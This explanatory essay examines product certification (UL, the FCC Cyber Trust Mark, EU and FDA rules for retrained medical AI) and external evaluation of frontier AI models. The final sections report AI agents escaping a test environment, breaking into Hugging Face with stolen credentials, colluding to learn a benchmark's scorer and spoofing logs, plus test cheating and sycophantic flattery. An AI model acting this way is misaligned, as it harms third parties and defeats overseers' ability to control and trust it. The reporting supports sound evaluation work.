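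That defence is weaker for UL 3115, which is an "outline of investigation" rather than a full consensus standard. Slone considers this an advantage because UL Solutions can update it quickly. But it also means the company writes the criteria, applies them and collects the fee. UL Solutions also sells advice on AI development, and lists "remediation support" as part of the evaluation. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certifiers to advise clients on the products they certify, so this support is legitimate only if it goes no further than explaining what failed.

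UL Solutions (2024) says on its website that it has processes to identify and manage conflicts between certification and consulting. It refuses to consult for customers whose medical devices it certifies under EU rules. Outsiders can check such a refusal more easily than an internal process.

### Documented failures and structural worries

The best-documented deception of UL was by Federal Pacific Electric, once a large American maker of circuit breakers. In 1980 its new owner, Reliance Electric, disclosed that the firm had deceived UL to get many of its breakers listed. A New Jersey court later found that the firm had knowingly sold breakers falsely labeled as tested to UL's standards. Millions of homes had the firm's breakers, and a breaker that fails to trip can start a fire.

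UL also listed the Omega fire sprinkler. In 1998 its maker recalled about 8.4 million of these sprinklers because a rubber seal could deteriorate after installation, and the sprinkler might then not open in a fire. UL's original test and factory visits had not kept the sprinkler off the market, because a new one could work properly.

These are failures of hardware certification. The worry about updates comes from what inspectors can see at a factory, and the worry about UL's ownership comes from who profits. Neither depends on a documented case of a download making a UL-certified product dangerous, or of UL Solutions passing a product to please a shareholder.

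### The Cyber Trust Mark and UL's ties to China

In December 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose UL Solutions to lead the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a new voluntary security labelling programme for connected household devices such as cameras and baby monitors. The lead administrator recommends standards and test procedures, and other administrators, mostly certification bodies, approve individual products.

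The label suits products that update better than a plain mark. Its QR code links to information such as how long the maker promises security updates. The label also covers the phone app and remote servers that a device needs, neither of which passes through a factory, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

In June 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr confirmed that the agency's national security council was reviewing the programme over possible ties to the Chinese government (Pearson, 2025, *FCC Reviewing Cyber Program on Possible China Links, Carr Says*). An internal FCC document obtained by Fox News pointed to UL's joint venture with a Chinese inspection company. The venture ran 18 testing locations in China, and the investigation called three of them "particularly alarming", according to TechRadar's *Firm overseeing FCC’s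 Cyber Trust Mark Program withdraws over ties to China*.

Critics of UL argued that Beijing could pressure its staff or partner in China. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence. Anne Neuberger, who worked on the programme in the Biden White House, answered that the FCC could simply require UL to test outside China, according to Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026). A former official told Cybersecurity Dive that if Beijing could coerce UL, "we have a broader problem", because UL tests so many other American products for safety.

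The FCC has published no finding that UL mishandled a test or leaked a client's secrets. UL withdrew on 19 December 2025, citing the work it had completed and "other considerations". Nextgov could not establish whether the inquiry caused the withdrawal, but Wiley attributes it partly to Carr's concerns.

### A label without products

The FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit, as the new lead administrator in April 2026. In August the FCC was still approving other administrators only conditionally, which does not allow them to grant labels, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026). They cannot get the accreditation they need until the FCC has adopted standards and test procedures.

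On 27 October the FCC asked for comments, due by 23 December, on the Cyber Trust Mark label's design, renewals and checks after sale. The agency also wants procedures for administrators that withdraw from the programme, according to Geller (2026) in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes to see labelled products in 2027, four years after the programme's announcement.

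A committee of stakeholders recommended renewing each certification every five years to spare makers the cost of more frequent renewals. FCC staff prefer three years and are considering more frequent checks for cameras, baby monitors and children's products, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). With monthly updates and the same invented 2% risk per update as in the smoke-alarm illustration, an update would have broken a certified property in about 52% of devices before a three-year renewal, and in about 70% before a five-year one. Checks triggered by updates would help more than a shorter renewal period.

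### Laboratories under foreign control

The FCC has gone further in a separate programme, in which laboratories test whether phones, computers and other electronics meet its radio rules. In May 2025 it barred laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) defines the term to include foreign adversaries and companies on several US government security lists, and counts a stake of 10% as ownership. Laboratories must also report every stake of 5% or more.

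The rule took effect on 8 September 2025. That day, the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled, and reported that four others' recognition had already expired. Several dozen laboratories have since lost access.

On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to bar all laboratories in countries that deny American laboratories equal treatment, including China, from testing US electronics starting in December 2028, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). Carr argued that the laboratories see confidential designs months before products go on sale and could let insecure equipment through. It is plausible that a government, rather than a client, could capture a laboratory in this way. But the new rule excludes laboratories based on location, whether they are careful or not. The FCC could have looked for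 false results directly by retesting samples.

The exclusion will also be hard to carry out. By Carr's figures, laboratories in China tested 82% of electronics in 2025, and laboratories in the United States tested about 4%. If the number of tests stayed the same, laboratories outside China would have to do about five and a half times as much work by the end of 2028. When the EU raised its standards for medical certifiers, it ended up with too few of them and had to extend old certificates for years.

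## Medical AI that changes after approval

Software that reads medical scans can become less accurate even if it hasn't changed, because a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat patients unlike those in the images it was trained on. The maker can often fix this by retraining the software on newer images, but the retrained version is not the one that reviewers approved. In the EU, makers submit such changes to a notified body before they release them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets a maker get a set of future changes approved along with the product.

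### Locked, retrained and learning models

A locked model always gives the same output for the same input because its parameters do not change after release. Most certification rules suit locked models well. A model that its maker retrains is also locked between releases, so the maker or a certifier can test each version before patients depend on it.

If a model keeps learning in use, each hospital's copy changes with the data it receives, so there is no single version to test. The model may also learn from diagnoses by doctors who had already seen its output, which can reinforce its own mistakes. When the FDA opened a debate on such products in 2019, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised until then typically used locked algorithms, which do not change with use.

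### One program and a new hospital

A hypothetical program flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those images first (the figures here are invented). The program flags 92% of collapsed lungs at the 30 hospitals that use it, but only 84% at a 31st hospital with a different make of X-ray machine. The maker adds scans from the new hospital to the training data and retrains the model, which then flags 91% there.

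The initial drop is realistic. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.931 on other images from the same systems but 0.815 on images from a third.

Retraining can also make the program worse at the 30 old hospitals, so the maker has to test it on scans from both groups. If the new hospital's test scans include 200 collapsed lungs and the program flags 182, its detection rate is 91%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point would take about 3,100 collapsed lungs, more than most hospitals see in years. Running the old and new versions on the same scans makes a difference easier to detect, but small declines can still go unnoticed.

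### Prior approval in Europe

In the EU, software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment usually falls into Class IIa or higher, so a notified body has to assess it. For the X-ray program, approval of the retraining would work as follows:

1. The maker describes the retraining and its test results to the notified body.
2. The notified body decides whether the program needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate, as Taylor Wessing explains.
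3. If a supplement is enough, the notified body verifies that the retrained program still meets the requirements and gives the maker a report with its reasons.
4. The maker releases the new version.
5. The notified body audits the maker at least once a year and renews the certificate at least every five years. For the renewal, the maker has to list all changes to the approved device, "including changes not yet notified" in the European Union's wording.

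That wording suggests legislators expected some changes to reach the notified body only at renewal. As with vehicle updates, the maker first has to recognise that a change needs approval.

Under a separate rule, devices still sold under certificates from the older directives can stay on the market during the transition only if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. Taylor (2023) reports in *Euro Roundup* that the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, rewrote its guidance on this threshold. Makers must justify case by case why a change is not significant and show their reasoning to an authority on request. The guidance's flow chart for software treats a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant and most bug fixes and security patches as minor.

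If the X-ray program still has an old certificate, the maker would have to get it certified under the new regulation before making a significant change. Certification could take longer than retraining the model, so the maker might reasonably leave the weaker model in place until the transition ends in 2027 or 2028. The rule is intended to keep untested changes off the market, but it can also prolong the use of an outdated model.

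Notified bodies can certify more flexibly by attaching conditions to a certificate, such as a duty to collect more data after release, but they seldom do. For *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025), Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues asked 40 notified bodies about high-risk devices they had certified between 2012 and 2021. Thirteen replied, and three of them had issued certificates with restrictions or conditions. These made up about 1% of an estimated 2,600 certificates.

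One notified body described three new devices whose makers had to enrol every implant in a registry, run a follow-up study and report on safety every three months. It later cancelled one certificate, lifted the restrictions on another device and had the third maker continue its study. None of the three devices was a diagnostic AI program, and the survey did not include 27 notified bodies, so it is weak evidence of current practice with software. But a notified body could use the same kind of condition to require the maker of the X-ray program to report the program's accuracy at each new hospital.

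### Models that learn in use

Prior approval is impractical for a product that changes itself every day. According to Taylor Wessing, the association of German notified bodies held that AI that continues to learn in the field cannot, in principle, be certified. Its maker might repeatedly have to report changes and get the product recertified.

RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory staff, interprets the same rules less strictly. A notified body can assess a "change envelope", a set of limits on how the device may change, and the maker can then sell the device as long as it stays within them. A program certified to detect one form of dementia could get better at detecting it, but if it began to detect another form, it would have a new intended purpose and need a new assessment.

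The German notified bodies have since moved closer to this view. In late 2024, they and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, published a questionnaire under which self-learning devices are still generally not certifiable unless the maker takes measures that keep the device operating safely within its validated range. The maker of the X-ray program could, for instance, have it run a fixed set of test scans after every adjustment and return to the previous version if its score fell.

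Such a safeguard is only as reliable as its test scans. If the hospital replaced its X-ray machines, the program could keep passing tests on images from the old machines while it got worse on current patients. Somebody would have to add recent scans with reliable diagnoses, which requires much of the labour that automatic learning was supposed to save.

### The AI Act from 2028

The EU's AI Act classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. Makers of such devices will have to meet requirements on training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. These requirements were due to apply in August 2027, but an amending law postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to CMS. Cooley says the amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026.

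Under the Act, the notified body checks the AI requirements during its ordinary assessment of a medical device, not in a second certification procedure. The Act also lets it examine the training and test data, and requires it to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the maker's. With the X-ray program, it could use scans the maker had never seen, which would be a good way to check whether the maker's test set was too easy.

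The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the maker did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count if the maker decided on them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. The maker of the X-ray program could use this exception by specifying which data the model may learn from, how much its performance may change and how the maker will check it.

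The exception applies only to the AI Act. Manufacturers must still submit planned changes under the device regulation, so they could have to wait for approval of a retrained model even if it needs no new assessment under the AI Act.

### The proposal to revise the device rules

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a way to close this gap. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, makers and notified bodies could agree on change plans in advance, and makers could then carry out the listed changes without a new approval. The proposal would also replace five-year certificates with risk-based periodic reviews and certificates with no fixed end date. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, strongly supports this and calls the five-year cycle an artificial bottleneck.

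The same proposal would reduce checks after certification. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* objects that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits, which the EU made compulsory after the PIP scandal. The association has an interest in the outcome because it represents German testing organisations that earn money from these audits. But its concern is reasonable, because change plans leave more testing to makers, which makes later checks more important.

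The Commission also wants to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Products in Section A have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For Section B products, most of those requirements apply only if legislators write them into the rules for that sector. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that a maker of AI software for detecting cancer already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so a separate pathway for its AI would add no meaningful check. This overstates the duplication because the Act puts both sets of requirements into one assessment, though the maker must still satisfy and document both.

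*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by the campaign group Health Action International, argues the opposite, warning that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations. The European doctors' association, CPME (2026), wants to keep the current arrangement, with more guidance for makers.

On 26 March 2026, a large majority in the European Parliament backed the move to Section B during negotiations on the law that postponed the AI Act's deadlines, according to Medical Device Network. Negotiators dropped the proposal. Medical devices remain fully within the Act, while machinery got an exemption, according to the law firm Freshfields. But the Commission gained the power to limit the Act's application where a sector's own law has similar requirements, SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports.

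By June 2026, national governments had nearly finished a first reading of the December 2025 proposal, and several supported limiting how the AI Act applies to medical devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements within the device rules. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. TÜV-Verband criticised the outcome that day for reducing independent checks and exempting devices from the AI Act. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a text, so prior approval and five-year certificates remain the law for now.

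### The American change plan

An American maker first decides itself whether a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If it decides the change could not, it records its reasons in its own files and releases the new version. Otherwise it applies to the FDA again. For a program like the X-ray reader, the maker would normally have to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers, but many AI imaging applications take about five months.

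In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve changes in advance. RAPS describes how these predetermined change control plans let makers alter a product within parameters agreed with the regulator. The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- The **description of changes** lists what the maker may alter. For the X-ray program, this could be retraining on scans from more hospitals and makes of machine, for the same patients and the same diagnosis. It also states whether an update goes to every hospital or only to some.
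- The **test protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the pass marks, such as flagging at least 90% of collapsed lungs at the new hospital and losing no more than one percentage point at the old ones.
- The **impact assessment** compares the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

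The plan allows the maker to release the retrained program without another application, but only if it passes. To add detection of broken ribs, the maker would need to file a new application, because the FDA did not approve that use. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

The law also stops standards from slipping as versions accumulate. A later applicant may compare its product only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker changed under its plan. Otherwise the applicant could rely on a version whose test results no regulator had seen.

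Only about one in ten of the AI devices authorised in 2025 have a plan, according to counts based on the FDA's public summaries. The share is much lower among all AI devices on the market, because most came before the guidance. Writing a plan is also difficult, since the maker has to choose tests and pass marks for a model it has not built yet. A maker that thinks its changes are minor may see no need for one.

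### Performance after approval

By early 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI devices. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined 950 of these devices and linked 182 recalls to 60 of them. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation accounted for many of them.

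The early recalls suggest that testing before approval missed some faults that were present from the start. They do not show that retraining made devices worse. The 60 devices include scanners and other equipment in which AI is only one part, so not every recall concerned the AI.

A Reuters investigation in February 2026 described a device that changed more drastically. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The reports are unconfirmed, and TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, said they show only that surgeons were using the device when something went wrong. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but use of the device may also have grown,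 and nobody can calculate whether the risk rose without knowing the number of operations.

Reports and recalls are even less informative about a program that flags images. If the X-ray program misses a collapsed lung, the radiologist may see it anyway and have no reason to report the miss to the FDA. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may never connect the error with the software. In September 2025, after decades of authorising AI devices, the FDA asked the public how to measure their performance in actual use, including how to detect a gradual loss of accuracy.

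Hospitals could detect a loss of accuracy by comparing the program's flags with final diagnoses each month. A large teaching hospital may have the staff to do this, but a small hospital probably does not. Small hospitals are also less likely to have supplied any of the scans the maker used to test the program.

### Reviewers and auditors

The FDA decides on applications and change plans, inspects device makers and oversees recalls. For some low- and moderate-risk devices, a maker can pay an accredited outside organisation to review its application and send a recommendation to the FDA, which still makes the final decision. In the EU, a notified body issues the certificate itself.

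Outside auditors have a larger role after approval. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use the same audit of a maker's quality system. Canada requires it for most devices, and the FDA accepts the audit reports in place of routine inspections. The maker chooses and pays an auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised. Several of these organisations also work as notified bodies in Europe.

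The audits follow a three-year cycle, with a full audit at the start, a smaller one in each of the next two years and then a renewal. Auditors grade the problems they find from 1 to 5. They must tell the regulators within five working days if they find a grade 5 problem, more than two grade 4 problems, a threat to public health or fraud. This duty limits the influence of the fees the maker pays, because an auditing organization that fails to report a serious finding risks losing its recognition in five countries at once.

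For the X-ray program, an MDSAP auditor could check whether the maker followed its change plan, kept the test scans separate from the training data and recorded who approved the release. The auditor would not normally run the program on new scans, so an audit is much more likely to catch a skipped test than one that was too easy.

### Copied data from testing laboratories

Device makers often hire testing laboratories to produce the results they submit to the FDA. In February 2024 the FDA warned makers that it was receiving a growing amount of unreliable data from such laboratories, including many in China and India. Some laboratories had fabricated results or copied them from tests of other devices. The FDA said it could not authorise devices based on such data, and told makers to examine a laboratory's work before submitting it.

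In September 2024 the FDA published warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Testing in Tianjin and an institute of Soochow University in Suzhou. Its inspectors had found poor record-keeping and supervision in both laboratories' animal tests, which check whether device materials harm living tissue. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would reject all study data from both laboratories until they had corrected the problems. Device makers that had relied on them for pending applications had to repeat the tests elsewhere, even if they had not known of the problems.

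The FDA is well placed to detect copied test results because it receives applications from competing makers and can notice when two unrelated devices have identical results. A single maker sees only its own report, in which copied figures may look normal. The FDA needs detailed data to make these comparisons, but under its separate scheme for accredited laboratories, makers can submit summaries of some safety tests instead of full reports. This saves reviewers time but leaves them with less to compare.

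The known cases concern laboratory tests of materials, not AI. For software like the X-ray program, the maker or its contractor usually assembles the test scans. Copying could mean that the same patients appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the program look more accurate than it is. Under a change plan, the FDA would see the results of later tests only if it asked for them or inspected the maker.

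### Makers that test their own updates

Under a change plan, the company that profits from an update also runs the test that permits its release. It need not falsify anything to get a misleading result. Suppose a retrained model that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker trains 20 such models and tests each on independent scans, the chance that at least one passes is

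1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In practice the maker would probably reuse the same scans for each test, so the results would not be independent. Reuse also lets engineers learn which scans the program gets wrong and adjust the next model to them, so the score rises without a matching gain for patients. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts and requires fresh scans.

Defenders of the plans reply that waiting for a regulator also harms patients. Suppose each hospital in the example sees 400 collapsed lungs a year. At the new hospital, the old model fails to flag 64 of them and the retrained one 36, so a five-month review would mean about 12 more missed flags. But if the update reduced accuracy by one percentage point at the 30 old hospitals, they would have about 120 more missed flags a year. Radiologists would still read the unflagged images, only later, so most missed flags would delay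 a diagnosis rather than prevent it.

With these figures, releasing the update at once is clearly better if the maker's tests can rule out a small loss at the old hospitals, and may be worse if they cannot. The maker could also avoid the choice by sending the update only to the new hospital, but it would then have to maintain and monitor two versions.

Defenders of these plans have a second argument, which is stronger in the United States than in Europe. Without a plan, an American maker can classify a retraining as minor and release it after only recording the decision in its own files. With a plan, the maker must at least commit to tests and pass marks before it knows the results, and the FDA can reject weak ones. In Europe, where a notified body is supposed to approve design changes beforehand, a plan would replace an outside check on each version with a single check on the method.

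Neither argument requires that only the maker hold the test scans. A university hospital or a public laboratory could keep a set that the maker never sees, add recent cases from several hospitals, and test each new version on it within a day or two. The FDA could also require makers to report the results of every test under a plan, including failures, which would reveal whether a company had trained 20 models to get one that passed.

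## External evaluation of frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. No organisation certifies these models the way a notified body certifies an X-ray program. The nearest equivalent is external evaluation, in which an organisation other than the developer tests the model, usually by agreement with the developer and often shortly before release. The evaluator may publish its findings but issues no certificate, and there is no common standard for passing.

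### Who tests and what they can see

Four organisations do much of this work. METR, an American non-profit, studies how well models carry out long tasks without human help. Apollo Research focuses on whether models deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the American institute that also validates cryptographic modules.

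Most external evaluators of frontier AI models are small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff, Apollo at 15 to 20 and UK AISI at more than 100 technical staff.

In a typical test, the evaluator sends tasks to the model through an online interface and grades the results. How much the evaluator can learn depends on what else the developer lets it see. The table follows Brundage and colleagues' categories.

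| Access | What the evaluator can examine | Practice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs | Usual |
| Grey-box | Also some of its workings, such as its written reasoning | Short pilots |
| White-box | Also its parameters and internal activity | Very limited |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, versions without safeguards | Very limited |

Laboratories that test American voting machines routinely read the source code, but most evaluators of frontier models have the same access as ordinary customers. The few with early access rarely get it more than a few weeks before launch, and they often have only days to finish testing. Validating a cryptographic module, which does far less than a frontier model, recently took almost a year.

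Developers negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each evaluation, and can influence its timing, its scope and what the evaluator publishes. The results often appear only in the developer's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Some cards do not name the evaluator or describe the method, so readers cannot tell whether the outside testing took three days or three weeks.

Even short tests can be useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may be capable of worse behaviour than the evaluator observed.

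### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented external evaluation of 2026 followed an accident at OpenAI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. At least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then announced that METR would assess what the agents had done.

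The agreement limited METR to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs, according to the text published by Redwood Research, a research group whose employee took part. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

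Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were not paid, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports. METR published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI released its own report the same day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and METR's team had not seen it in advance.

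OpenAI could redact METR's report, so METR stated at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and lets readers know whether the published version is misleading, information that few system cards provide.

Noze reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Their apparent aim was to find out how the ExploitGym test's scoring program worked. Noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An investigator who trusted every log would therefore have misunderstood part of what happened, much as TÜV Rheinland's auditors did with PIP's batch files.

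The investigators saw far more than evaluators usually do. But because of the agreed scope, the public could not learn from their report whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent another attack.

### Longer and deeper engagements in 2026

In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable models and to internal information, according to PulseAugur's *METR*, an automated news summary. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have kept them going against serious countermeasures. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically. Brundage and colleagues had found that evaluators mostly test models that are about to go on sale and rarely examine how a company uses AI internally, a gap that these exercises would address.

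After incidents in its own testing, Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement with METR that both sides can agree to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that Anthropic's November system card includes a METR report on the model's capabilities.

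An eight-week evaluation with access to staff is a large improvement on a six-day one with a narrow scope, but the developer still chooses whether to allow it. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### Access that depends on goodwill

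Evaluators rely on a mixture of donations and payments from developers. Paying them from a neutral fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would probably help, but they would still depend on developers for access to models, which is the stronger dependence. METR took no fee for its six days at OpenAI, yet it had a strong reason to avoid a dispute because it needs the company's permission to examine the next model.

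For an unpaid evaluator, B in the Gujarat inequality is the loss of future access rather than the loss of business. The other side of the inequality is small because outsiders can almost never detect a softened sentence in a report based on confidential data.

Government institutes have a secure income but face a similar problem when access is voluntary. UK AISI works closely with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Close cooperation gets faults repaired quickly but also gives the institute a reason to avoid embarrassing a partner.

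A developer's power over its evaluators has limits. If a company excluded METR after a critical report, journalists and customers would probably notice, and its competitors could advertise their own openness. Duflo and colleagues measured how far pollution auditors softened their findings, but nobody has done the same for AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure as something evaluators "may face", and many of these authors work for evaluation organisations. They know the conditions well, but they would also benefit from rules that required more audits.

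Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill to keep their tests valid. Developers often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions. If a developer did train on them, later models could score well by reproducing memorized answers, and the evaluator would have to write new questions after every engagement.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few further details, Chan reports.

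The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. He wrote that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no more specific reason. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

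An outsider who has not seen the messages and the policies cannot tell which account is right. A company that invites evaluators in still has legitimate secrets, and a well-meaning employee could tell METR too much. But OpenAI may instead have used a vague policy against people whose candour had become inconvenient.

The dismissals may affect future evaluations whichever account is true. An outside team with six days on site depends on employees to explain which logs exist and what they mean. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. The three researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement over safety. Anthropic gave staff written permission to give METR confidential information, which removes some of the uncertainty about what they can disclose, at least for one investigation.

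### A leaderboard and a worn-out benchmark

Many buyers and journalists compare models by their public scores, which developers have strong reasons to improve. On LMArena, one of the best-known rankings, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating that put it second on LMArena. The rating was for an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters, and changed its rules. The version Meta had released later ranked around 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test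 questions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then examined the ranking more generally. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the Llama 4 release, and that large developers could do this and publish only their best result. Private testing inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose chance alone moves each version's rating up or down by a typical 10 points (an invented figure). The best of 27 equal versions would then come out about

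2.0 × 10 = 20 points

above its true level, because the expected maximum of 27 normally distributed draws lies about two standard deviations above the average.

Large developers also received more data on what visitors ask and prefer. In the researchers' experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test. LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures and said any developer could submit more versions. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The argument about picking the best of many attempts holds regardless of who makes it, and it applies equally to a medical device maker that trains 20 models before one passes.

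A benchmark can also become less useful as it ages. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and in each one a model has to change a program so that it passes a set of tests. For more than a year, AI developers used the benchmark to advertise their models' coding skills. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

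OpenAI gave two reasons. First, leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory, so a correct answer no longer proved skill. Similarly, the 16 drug codes allegedly typed into eClinicalWorks' program did not prove that it could look up a drug. Second, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% (about 82) of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a score well above 84% may depend partly on memory or on luck in matching the tests' arbitrary demands. Memorization raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can correct a published score by simply adding or subtracting a few points.

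Models can also cheat on tests when the developer didn't plan it. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own tests, and it treats the rates it measures as lower limits because the monitor misses some cases. In one exercise that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

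### One name, several models

A frontier model's name is a poor guide to which version a customer is using. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year. METR and Apollo Research tested the model in 2024. Such test results can quickly stop applying, as shown by an update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025.

The update made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and reinforced anger and doubts. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

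Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which softened the flattery within hours. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. In less than a week, ChatGPT had served the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. An evaluator who tested it through ChatGPT from Thursday to Tuesday would have averaged results from all of these versions.

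The 2024 evaluations were not wrong, but they covered neither the flattering model nor the one with changed instructions. Repeating them on the update might not have helped, since tests for dangerous capabilities can give the same result for a flattering model as for a blunt one. Users noticed the problem within two days because it appeared in ordinary conversation. They would have been much less likely to notice a change in the model's responses to rare, dangerous requests.

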